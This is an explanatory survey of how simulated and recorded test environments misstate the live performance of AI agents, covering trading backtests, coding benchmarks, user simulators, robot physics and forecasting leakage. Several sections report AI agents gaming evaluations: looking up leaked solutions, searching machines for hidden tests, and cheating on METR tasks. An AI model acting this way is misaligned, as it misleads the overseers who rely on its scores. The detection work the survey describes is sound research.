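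Live trading removes future information, but its results still mix skill with market exposure and luck. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their company ran. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days, and only 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so the results reflect both the fees and the agents' choices. The second group traded mostly with pretend money at live prices. Its simulated exchange charged no funding costs and assumed that trades never moved the price, so this live test still contained artefacts.

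Current evidence supports using a cleaned backtest more to reject agents than to approve them. Most of the known leaks raise scores, so an agent that shows no skill even with their help is unlikely to show much without them. A good score is harder to interpret, because an undiscovered leak could explain it.

Settling the dispute would take a larger version of the FinForesight comparison that includes agents developers have tuned against the backtest. Several dozen frozen agents and a fixed reference agent would answer questions in a cleaned backtest, then new questions of the same kind live. If the gap between backtest and live scores were as small for the tuned agents as for the reference agent, and the agents ranked the same in both tests, the backtest could stand in for live testing on that kind of question. If tuning widened the gap, either a channel would still be open or the tuning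 would have fitted chance patterns in that set of questions. Rerunning the tuned agents on fresh backtest questions could show which, because only an open channel would keep raising their scores there.

Forecasting could give an answer much sooner than trading. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the questions are independent, about 1,200 questions in each set would measure one agent's gap to within 0.02. Related questions, such as several about the same election, would increase the number of questions needed.

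## Do more capable models exploit their environments more?

A leak in a recorded environment raises a model's score only if the model finds and uses it, so the same flawed test can inflate one model's score but not another's. Researchers disagree about whether exploitation grows or fades as models improve. Some expect it to fade, because a model that can do the real task has less need to exploit an artefact, and real skill carries over to live use. Others expect it to grow, because a stronger model finds errors that a weaker one misses.

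Both effects can operate at once. If a test environment contains its own answers, the inflation of a model's score is roughly

inflation = share of runs in which it looks × share of those in which it finds the answer × share of those it would otherwise have failed

The score a model gains from a leaked answer depends on its tendency to look for the answer, its ability to find it, and how often it would have failed without it. Greater capability should raise the second factor and lower the third. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both look for the answer in 80% of runs. The weak model finds it half the time and would have failed 60% of those tasks without it, so it gains 24 percentage points. The strong model finds it 90% of the time but would have failed only 15% of those tasks, so it gains about 11 points, even though it uses the leak more often.

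### An early experiment with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide the best-known early evidence for the second view in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four environments where the reward differed from what the designer wanted, and made some agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control or clearer observations. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the intended one. In some cases the intended reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, larger networks learned to hold cars back on a slip road so that the motorway kept moving.

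A perfect traffic simulator would not have prevented this, because blocking a slip road could raise average speed on a real motorway too. The experiment shows that stronger optimisation can find flaws that weaker optimisation misses, but not that it widens the reality gap. Pan's agents also learned everything from a single reward, whereas a coding agent already has habits from earlier training when it is tested.

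### Coding agents with the solution in reach

SWE-Bench Pro tests coding agents on real software projects. Each agent gets a copy of a project from just before somebody fixed a bug or added a feature, and has to make the same change. Hidden tests then check the result. The copy includes the project's version history, which should end before the change. In the public copies, agents could often still recover later changes, including the one that solved the task.

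Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 17 models on the original copies and on cleaned ones with identical code but no later history. There were 731 tasks, and each model normally attempted each one five times. These are the success rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Original copies | Cleaned copies | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
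| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |

The other ten models' scores changed by less than 2 points. The paper's summary reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, a figure that excludes Qwen3-Coder Next.

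In the original copies, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all beat the older models listed above them. In the cleaned copies, none of them does, and Opus 4.6 scores 3 points below Opus 4.5. The Sonnet and GPT differences there are too small to interpret, since each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. A developer comparing versions on the original copies would have mistaken greater use of the leak for progress.

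The full set of 17 models doesn't fit the view that newer models exploit more, although these three pairs do. The rank correlation between a model's cleaned score and the points it lost is about −0.06. Random error in the cleaned scores pushes that figure down slightly, but there is no sign of a strong relationship in either direction. GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest cleaned score and lost about 1 point, while Qwen3-Coder Next had the lowest and lost the most.

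Gupta and colleagues also separated ability from tendency by telling four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing anything. The table shows how much higher each model scored in the original copies than in the cleaned ones, without and with that instruction.

| Model | Cleaned score | Gain, no instruction | Gain, told to read history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.4% | 14.4 | 21.1 |
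| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.7% | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.7% | −0.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.2% | 1.5 | 3.7 |

Qwen3.6 27B could exploit the leak nearly as well as Qwen3-Coder Next but rarely did so unprompted. Its small drop in the cleaned copies is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under a different prompt, or after further training that rewarded reading the history. Some of the gain in the last column may be legitimate, because earlier history can also help an engineer understand the code. Running the same instruction in the cleaned copies would have measured the legitimate part.

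### How often agents look for the answer

Removing the later history does not stop agents from looking for it. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models in project copies without that history. Agents with internet access could still try to fetch the finished version of the project. A panel of three language models read the log of each run and judged whether the agent had looked for an existing solution or tried to reproduce one from memory. The panel found such attempts in 55.5% to 91.0% of runs, depending on the model, the benchmark and internet access.

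The researchers then added an instruction to write an original solution. Attempts fell to between 0.9% and 14.2% of runs. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks from public projects:

| Model | Internet, standard prompt | Internet, original solution | No internet, standard prompt | No internet, original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
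| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

When the models had internet access, the instruction lowered their scores by 7 to 13 points, to about what they scored without access. When they had no access, the instruction barely lowered their scores. This is good evidence that the agents had earned the lost points by looking up solutions, and that the instruction did not make them worse programmers.

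With internet access and the standard prompt, Qwen used a shortcut to solve the task in 72.1% of its runs. Its score fell only 12.7 points when it was told to work independently, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting shortcuts therefore greatly overstates how much they inflate the score, especially for a strong model on tasks it can solve without them.

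On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks, the models tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs under the standard prompt but succeeded much less often. The instruction changed scores by between −5.6 and +4.7 points. Because there was little for the agents to find, the attempt rate here measures almost only their tendency to try shortcuts.

The instruction asked for originality, but it also listed forbidden sources and warned that the work would be thrown away if the agent used them. The judges may also have overstated the fall in attempts. In a human check of Qwen's runs with internet access and the new instruction, people saw attempts in 33% of runs and the judges in 21%. The check favoured tasks on which the settings had produced different results, so neither figure is a typical rate. Even so, a few sentences changed the models' tendency to make such attempts far more than they could have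 changed the models' ability.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for the same behaviour on 20 difficult tasks from a private collection, drawn from the Linux kernel and two other large projects. Gui removed the code's later history, blocked the internet and let the agents only read the code and propose a plan. Eight models from five developers each attempted every task three times, and nearly all of them searched for the answer anyway. Some also searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, a DeepSeek model described the setup as a benchmark in its written reasoning and speculated about where the fix might still be found.

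Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, was the exception. Its only flagged behaviour was on a build-system task, where Gui considers the same kind of search ordinary engineering. Opus 4.6 lost more points than any other Claude model when Gupta's team removed the leak, so the tendency may have fallen between versions while capability rose. But the two studies used different tasks and instructions, and Gui did not test Opus 4.6.

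Within other families the direction varies. On the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks other than the build-system one, Gui flagged Kimi K3 on three and the older Kimi K2.7 on none, but flagged MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1-Flash on eight each. A task counts if the model tried an exploit at least once in three runs, so the counts don't show how often each model tries. The study left out GPT and Qwen models.

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learned in training environments that leaked the answer, which would explain why they search even where there is nothing to find. However, Gui did not observe any model's training. Testing the explanation would require training copies of one model in leaky and in sealed environments, then comparing them in sealed ones. If Gui is right, models will keep searching in live use, where there is no leaked answer, and an agent on a programmer's own computer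 might search through private files or credentials.

Attempts were also more common on the harder tasks. This could explain why some results conflict, because a stronger model finds fewer tasks in a fixed benchmark hard enough to prompt an attempt. But test designers keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones, so the behaviour could return with each new benchmark.

### When exploitation spoils the measure of capability

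The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and it had the highest rate of cheating of any publicly tested model.

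METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR warns that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement.

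Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an 11.3-hour horizon puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That figure counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which assumes the model could not have solved any of those tasks without cheating. Ludwig's results make that unlikely for at least some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated most, but its true horizon could be well above 11.3 hours, so it is little help in deciding whether exploitation rises with capability. An evaluator would have to rerun it on tasks where the shortcuts no longer work to find out what it could do without them.

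### Are stronger models better stand-ins for people?

Developers of customer-service agents often use a second language model as part of the simulator, to play the customer. If stronger models imitated people more faithfully, simulated customers would introduce fewer artefacts, although stronger agents would also be better at finding other artefacts in the simulator.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. The simulators and people played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four covered conversational behaviour, such as how much information the customer gave at once, and two covered how closely the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings matched the results with human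 customers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, it used polite wording in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and simulators tended to volunteer details that a person would give only when asked. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

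Fidelity rose with general capability only in the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. In other families it often fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at imitating an impatient customer, though the study did not test this. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better, with scores between 46.9 and 67.2. Asking GPT-5-mini to act more like a real customer lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6 in a test on 50 tasks, because it exaggerated some behaviours.

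The overall score can hide how well a simulator predicts an agent's success with people, which is what a developer most needs to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.1 points across groups of similarly difficult tasks, the same as the difference between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1 sounded more human, but the difference with it was 17.2 points. Averaging over groups of tasks may conceal errors on individual ones.

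In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play shop customers. A GPT-4o agent's success rate across 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer. The comparison with people used 18 tasks and only one model as the customer, also GPT-4o, so it does not show whether a stronger model would have behaved more like people.

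On the hardest of those tasks, the agent always failed with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. If the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better in new runs with any customer.

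The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its average error was 11.7 points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for the first). Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya.

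Neither study trained an agent against its simulated customers, so these gaps are ordinary distribution shift. Training could widen them, because an agent rewarded for serving patient customers who volunteer every detail doesn't need to learn to ask for a missing order number.

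## Tests before release that need no live data

Neither a model's capability nor its version number reliably predicts whether it will exploit a particular environment, so developers have to check each policy, ideally before release, when a failure does little harm. The tests below need no new live data, although some rely on older live results.

### Removing a suspected artefact

The most direct test is to remove the suspected artefact, keep everything else the same, and rerun the policy, as Gupta and colleagues did when they deleted later history from software projects. If the score falls, the policy may have been relying on the artefact.

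Part of the fall in score may be chance. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the difference between two runs in the same environment has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so a 5-point fall after the change is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Running the agent several times in the unchanged environment shows how much its score varies by chance.

The change may also make the task harder for every policy. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on Atari games, used to respond to the same actions in the same way every time, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested such an agent, called the Brute, and introduced sticky actions, which sometimes make the game repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.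 This separated the Brute from agents that had learned more robust policies. But *Dopamine* (2018) showed that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of ordinary learning agents too, although the better of the two agents it compared stayed ahead. This test therefore also needs a reference policy. If the trained policy loses 30 points and the reference loses 10, reliance on the artefact explains about 20 points of the trained policy's loss.

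Exact replay in a physics engine can remove chance from the comparison. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why objects shot out of containers after a robot had put them down correctly. They recorded every physics step of robot benchmark runs and replayed them with one setting changed. In one run, a can left a basket at 22 metres per second. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, although the two were not touching, and had then pushed them apart within a single 4-millisecond step.

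In the replays, they limited how fast the engine could push the object between 0.1 seconds before the fault and 0.2 seconds after it. Of the 40 runs with such a fault that the model LingBot-VA had failed on five container tasks, 21 now succeeded. Of the 19 runs with a fault in which it had succeeded, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket, 10 now failed. Its overall success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 runs without a fault, and no outcome changed.

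A replay repeats the recorded actions, so it cannot show what the policy would have done if the can had stayed put. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the engine and let LingBot-VA choose its actions again, it succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 89 before the repair. On 39 other tasks its results barely changed (719 successes out of 780, compared with 721 before). This artefact mostly lowered scores, so it is not a case of exploitation, but the same procedure would work for an artefact that raised them.

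A removal test gives the wrong answer if the agent can still reach what the developer removed. *Kepler* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much a set of helper tools contributed to agents' scores on puzzle games. The control agents were supposed to work without the tools, but the files were still on the disk, and all six agents found and used them. The researchers withdrew their published claim that the tools made almost no net difference.

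Removing too much can also distort a test's result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents that had found stored answers scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. The score was 68.1% after the researchers deleted the answers, but they also took away the agents' file tools, which may explain part of the 31.9-point difference.

### Running the policy in a second simulator

A second simulator can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes this procedure for a humanoid robot. After training, the developers run the policy in MuJoCo, which has its own physics code. They then run it in another simulator, Webots, with the robot model and interface intended for deployment. If it fails in either, they can adjust the training data, randomisation ranges or simulator settings and retrain before risking the hardware.

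In Singh's audit, a test of this kind exposed the policies that always fell. But the score in the second simulator also has to measure how well a policy does the task. When Singh later ranked nine versions of the learned simulator by how well their policies did in MuJoCo, two versions whose policies stood still came third and fourth. Those policies lost no points for falling, and the original score did not penalise standing still enough.

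Comparing two simulators can expose an error only if they don't share it. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo, with its default settings, in 5%, so comparing the two engines would have revealed the fault. But they found the fault in RoboTwin, one of several benchmarks that run on PhysX. In RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, 7 of 40 runs contained similar ejections. A developer who used RoboDojo to check a RoboTwin score could have encountered the same kind of fault in both and concluded that the policy was clumsy.

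Different engines can share errors too. If both load the same description of the robot, a wrong mass in that file affects both. If neither models the play in the gears, a policy that depends on perfect gears will pass in both.

The second test may also leave out the difficult part of the task. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to another engine, Newton. To get stable contact in Newton, the researchers simplified the shapes of the finger pads and mug handle, and standardised the lift that followed. The test can therefore show that the gripper reaches the handle and closes at the right time, but it is much weaker evidence that the grip would hold a real mug.

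### Running a policy that already works

If two simulators disagree, the developer still has to find out which one is wrong. A policy that already works live can help, because it should also work in an accurate simulator. Singh's walk test applies this idea.

RoboTwin has something close to a trusted policy, a scripted demonstration that is given the exact position of every object. The benchmark runs this demonstration on each arrangement of objects before scoring a model on it, and skips the arrangement if the demonstration fails. On the can-and-basket task it skipped 22 arrangements, and Zhou and colleagues found that the can had shot out in 16 of them. With the limit on how fast the engine could push the can, 13 of the 22 demonstrations succeeded. The failures were a sign of a problem in the simulator, but the published scores didn't reflect it because the benchmark had skipped those arrangements.

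Running a trusted policy in the simulator reveals errors that make good behaviour fail, but it usually misses errors that make bad behaviour succeed, because the policy does not go where those errors are. The delivery robot's corridor policy scores −20 in both the simulator and the building, so the simulator would pass this test even though its door is wrongly open. Developers who have kept policies that failed live can run those as well. If the door policy failed in the building last month but succeeds in the simulator today, something about the simulator's door is wrong.

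### Looking for impossible results

Some scores and movements are possible only if the simulator is wrong. Wall sliding in Habitat, for example, could make a robot's recorded path shorter than any route that goes around the walls. The developer can calculate limits in advance, such as the length of the shortest valid route, and flag every run that breaks one.

Zhou and colleagues used the speed of a falling object as a limit. An object that falls from rest through a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.8 m/s². A can that falls 10 cm reaches 1.4 m/s, and it would have to fall about 25 metres to reach the 22 m/s in the basket run. Their program flags an object that starts moving suddenly after a contact if its speed is more than 1.5 times the speed its fall would produce. It ignores cases where the robot was pushing the object along with something else, such as a basket.

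Five robotics engineers then watched a sample of the flagged clips. On the can-and-basket task, they judged 37 of 40 to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the checked flags marked real faults. The program is therefore useful for choosing which runs a person should watch, but not for correcting scores automatically.

A perfect score can be a sign that a question-answering agent has found stored answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the agents that did so scored 100% on all six test suites, where clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. But one suite had only nine cases, and an agent could get all nine right without cheating. Adding a case whose official answer can't be reached by honest analysis provides much clearer evidence, because an agent that gives that answer must have seen it.

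*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends a similar trap, called a canary. The developer hides random values in parts of the environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one of these values appears in the agent's work, the agent has read something it should not have, and its score is unreliable. The test misses an agent that reads a hidden answer but never repeats the canary beside it.

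Exploits with believable scores don't exceed any limit, so somebody also has to read the runs, starting with the highest-scoring ones. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents across many software environments, developers first found many kinds of environment flaw by reading runs rather than by reviewing code. Language models can help. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), one caught 82% of exploits at a 5% false-alarm rate when it saw the agent's reasoning, actions and results, but only 44% without the reasoning.

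### Correcting for the number of attempts

If a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.7 is the best of a thousand, the optimiser's curse has probably inflated that ratio. The inflation may be hard to spot, because a ratio of 1.7 is possible and the strategy's trades may show nothing odd. In 2014, David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues published two statistics for this problem.

The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, estimates how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the record does poorly on the rest:

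1. Cut the record into 16 blocks of time.
2. Use eight blocks to choose the best strategy and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to divide the blocks.
3. For each division, find the chosen strategy's relative rank ω in the test blocks, where values near 1 are best and 0.5 is the median.
4. Calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative if the strategy ranks below the median.
5. PBO is the share of divisions in which λ is zero or less.

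If none of the strategies has skill, the winner in one half will finish below the median in the other about half the time, so PBO will be around 0.5. A low PBO means the winner in one half tends to finish above the median in the other.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, or DSR, compares the winner with the best score that luck alone would be expected to produce. If N strategies have no skill and their estimated Sharpe ratios have a variance of V, the expected best is approximately

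SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For 1,000 strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is what chance produces with four years of data, the result is

SR₀ = 0.5 × (0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38) ≈ 1.63

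So a developer who tests 1,000 worthless strategies should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. The DSR then asks how clearly the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds this:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns, s is their skewness, and k is their kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. Both Sharpe ratios must be per period, so an annual figure must be divided by √252, or about 15.9, when the returns are daily.

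Suppose the winner has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over four years of normally distributed daily returns. It would score above 0.999 if it were the only strategy tested, but it scores about 0.63 as the best of 1,000. To reach the usual standard of 0.95, the best of 1,000 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

Both statistics depend on knowing every strategy the developer tried, and people tend to forget or leave out failed attempts. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system in which a language model assembles strategies from a fixed set of tools and the system records each one it tests. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for US stocks, of which 99 were valid. Including the comparison strategies, the system recorded 102 trials. It chose the best strategy using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested it on data from 2022 to 2025.

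| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 102 trials | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Buy and hold all the stocks | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Planted strategy that knows tomorrow's returns | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |

(The DSR for buying and holding counts it as a single strategy fixed in advance.)

The DSR gave reason to doubt the model's strategy, and later data confirmed that doubt. PBO was only 0.01 and gave no warning. The winner's return almost vanished, but it still ranked high because most of the other strategies lost money. In a separate search of 39 exchange-traded funds, PBO was 0.80, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

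Neither statistic can detect leakage. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed with a perfect DSR because its results were too good to be luck. Its Sharpe ratio of about 35 would have failed an impossible-score check, but a subtler leak might pass both that check and the DSR. The system guards against leakage mainly by giving the model no tool that uses future data.

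The correction can also reject strategies that work. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.6, it takes about eleven years of data for that ratio to reach twice its standard error, even before correcting for the number of strategies tried. In five smaller searches by Gencay, the winning strategies all made money from 2022 to 2025, but none passed the DSR. The record of trials also omits those that other people ran earlier, and the language model may have read about which of them worked.

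### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

The usual way to check whether a forecasting model has memorised answers is to compare its scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly flag models that have not memorised the answers. They gave five leading models only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions.

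The reason is recency. A model knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse as the questions move further past the cutoff. Leakage produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie prove that scored forecasts alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish recency from leakage, and they suggest two sources of the outside information needed.

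One is the exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there is a sign of leakage. The other is a control model with no leaked answers in the test period and similar recency. Suppose the tested model's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the control's goes from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same mix of questions. Leakage then explains

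(0.20 − 0.15) − (0.22 − 0.19) = 0.02

and the leakage-adjusted score for the earlier period is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. Suppose an event happened, and the model would have forecast it at 40% without the leak, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partial leak moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Moving the forecast halfway therefore gives three quarters of the possible improvement.

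To test the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. At the cutoff, the copy that had seen the outcomes got worse by 0.052, and the other copy by 0.012. The leak had actually inflated the first copy's score by an average of 0.024, about half the measured jump. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its later forecasts and made the jump larger. A jump is therefore good evidence of a leak, but it can overstate how much the leak raised the score.

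They then tested commercial models. When they compared four of them with models that had different cutoffs, none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. But GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 in a closer comparison, with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. That result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The first comparison could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so the models that passed may still have smaller leaks.

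### Auditing the test environment

Sometimes the environment gives the agent false information, and the result looks like the agent's own behaviour. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a sandbox imitating a small Hong Kong investment firm with 415 contact records. An agent had to email performance updates to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. Voroshilov measured whether the agent would contact people who had not agreed to marketing.

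Four faults in the sandbox produced wrong results without any error message:

- If the agent phrased a search in a way the database did not recognise, the database returned no matches.
- If the agent misspelled a field name, the database ignored that condition, and the agent could receive every record while believing it had filtered them.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent could not notice its own mistakes.
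- A broad search returned only the first fifty records, which were the ones with the fewest consent problems. An agent that tried to contact ineligible people could not find them.

The last fault made the agent look safer than it was. No failing test revealed it, but Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. A script now performs fifteen checks before every run.

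The study's analysis also had errors. One summary table left out a type of violation, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zero. An audit should therefore send the environment both good and bad requests, compare its replies with known answers, and confirm that every outcome the study measures can occur and reaches the final table.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* also suggests testing an environment by telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent finds no way to cheat before the money runs out, the developer treats the environment as effectively secure, although a stronger agent or one with a larger budget might succeed.

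### Artefacts that nobody thought of

All these tests depend on what people think could be wrong. Developers choose which artefact to remove, which limits to treat as impossible to exceed and which bad requests to send. Even a second simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. When the developers in *Avalon-M1* blocked one way to cheat, agents tried another. For example, after losing access to the answers in a project's version history, they looked for them on the network. The recommended response is to block the whole category, here any access to the answer, but developers can do that only for categories they recognise.

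The tests in this section could all miss a door that is locked only at night. The delivery robot's 12-second route through it is physically possible, and a second simulator built from the same floor plan would also leave the door open.

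## Estimating live performance from a small number of live trials

One delivery after dark would show that the door is locked at night, even if nobody had suspected it. If one delivery in ten happens at night and the developer picks trial times at random, 20 live trials have an 88% chance of including at least one night delivery. But a robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere between about 46% and 88%. A simulator can run the same policy thousands of times and give a much more precise success rate, but that rate may differ from the one in the real building. A few live trials can show how large the difference is. Developers use them to check whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, or to correct its score for one policy.

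### Measuring how well a simulator ranks policies

Rank correlation compares each policy's place in the simulated ranking with its place in the live one. It is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if one reverses the other. For N policies without ties, where d_i is the difference between policy i's two places,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (N(N² − 1))

Rank correlation ignores the size of the performance difference between misranked policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 68% and 30% of live trials. One simulator swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the live results, but the first mistake lowers the live success rate by 2 percentage points and the second could lower it by 38.

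Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to separate such cases. Let R_i be policy i's live score. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, their violation v(i, j) is |R_i − R_j|, and otherwise it is zero. Then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j v(i, j)

MMRV is the average, over all policies, of the worst misranking that involves each one. The first simulator has an MMRV of 1.3 points and the second 25.3. Li and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues had used for navigation. The correlation is lower when a simulator's scores rise unevenly with live scores, even if the ranking is right, and it is unstable when the policies perform similarly. MMRV, however, is always low when the policies perform similarly live, no matter how badly the simulator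 ranks them.

The measure came with SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot test setups. Li and colleagues fitted the arm's controller to recorded movements and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, but did not try to copy the real scenes exactly. Over about 1,500 test runs, the simulated scores of policies trained on real data correlated strongly with their live scores.

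### Correlations for newer robot policies

SIMPLER seems to work less well for newer policies. Jain, Zhang and colleagues point out in *POLARIS* that most recent policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which a fixed background photograph cannot support. Results from their simulator, which is built from short video scans of real scenes, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.83 with live results.

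*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. Five policies attempted tabletop tasks in simulation and on a real arm, while the researchers varied the images, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. These are the rank correlations with the live results:

| Simulator | Images | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
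|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

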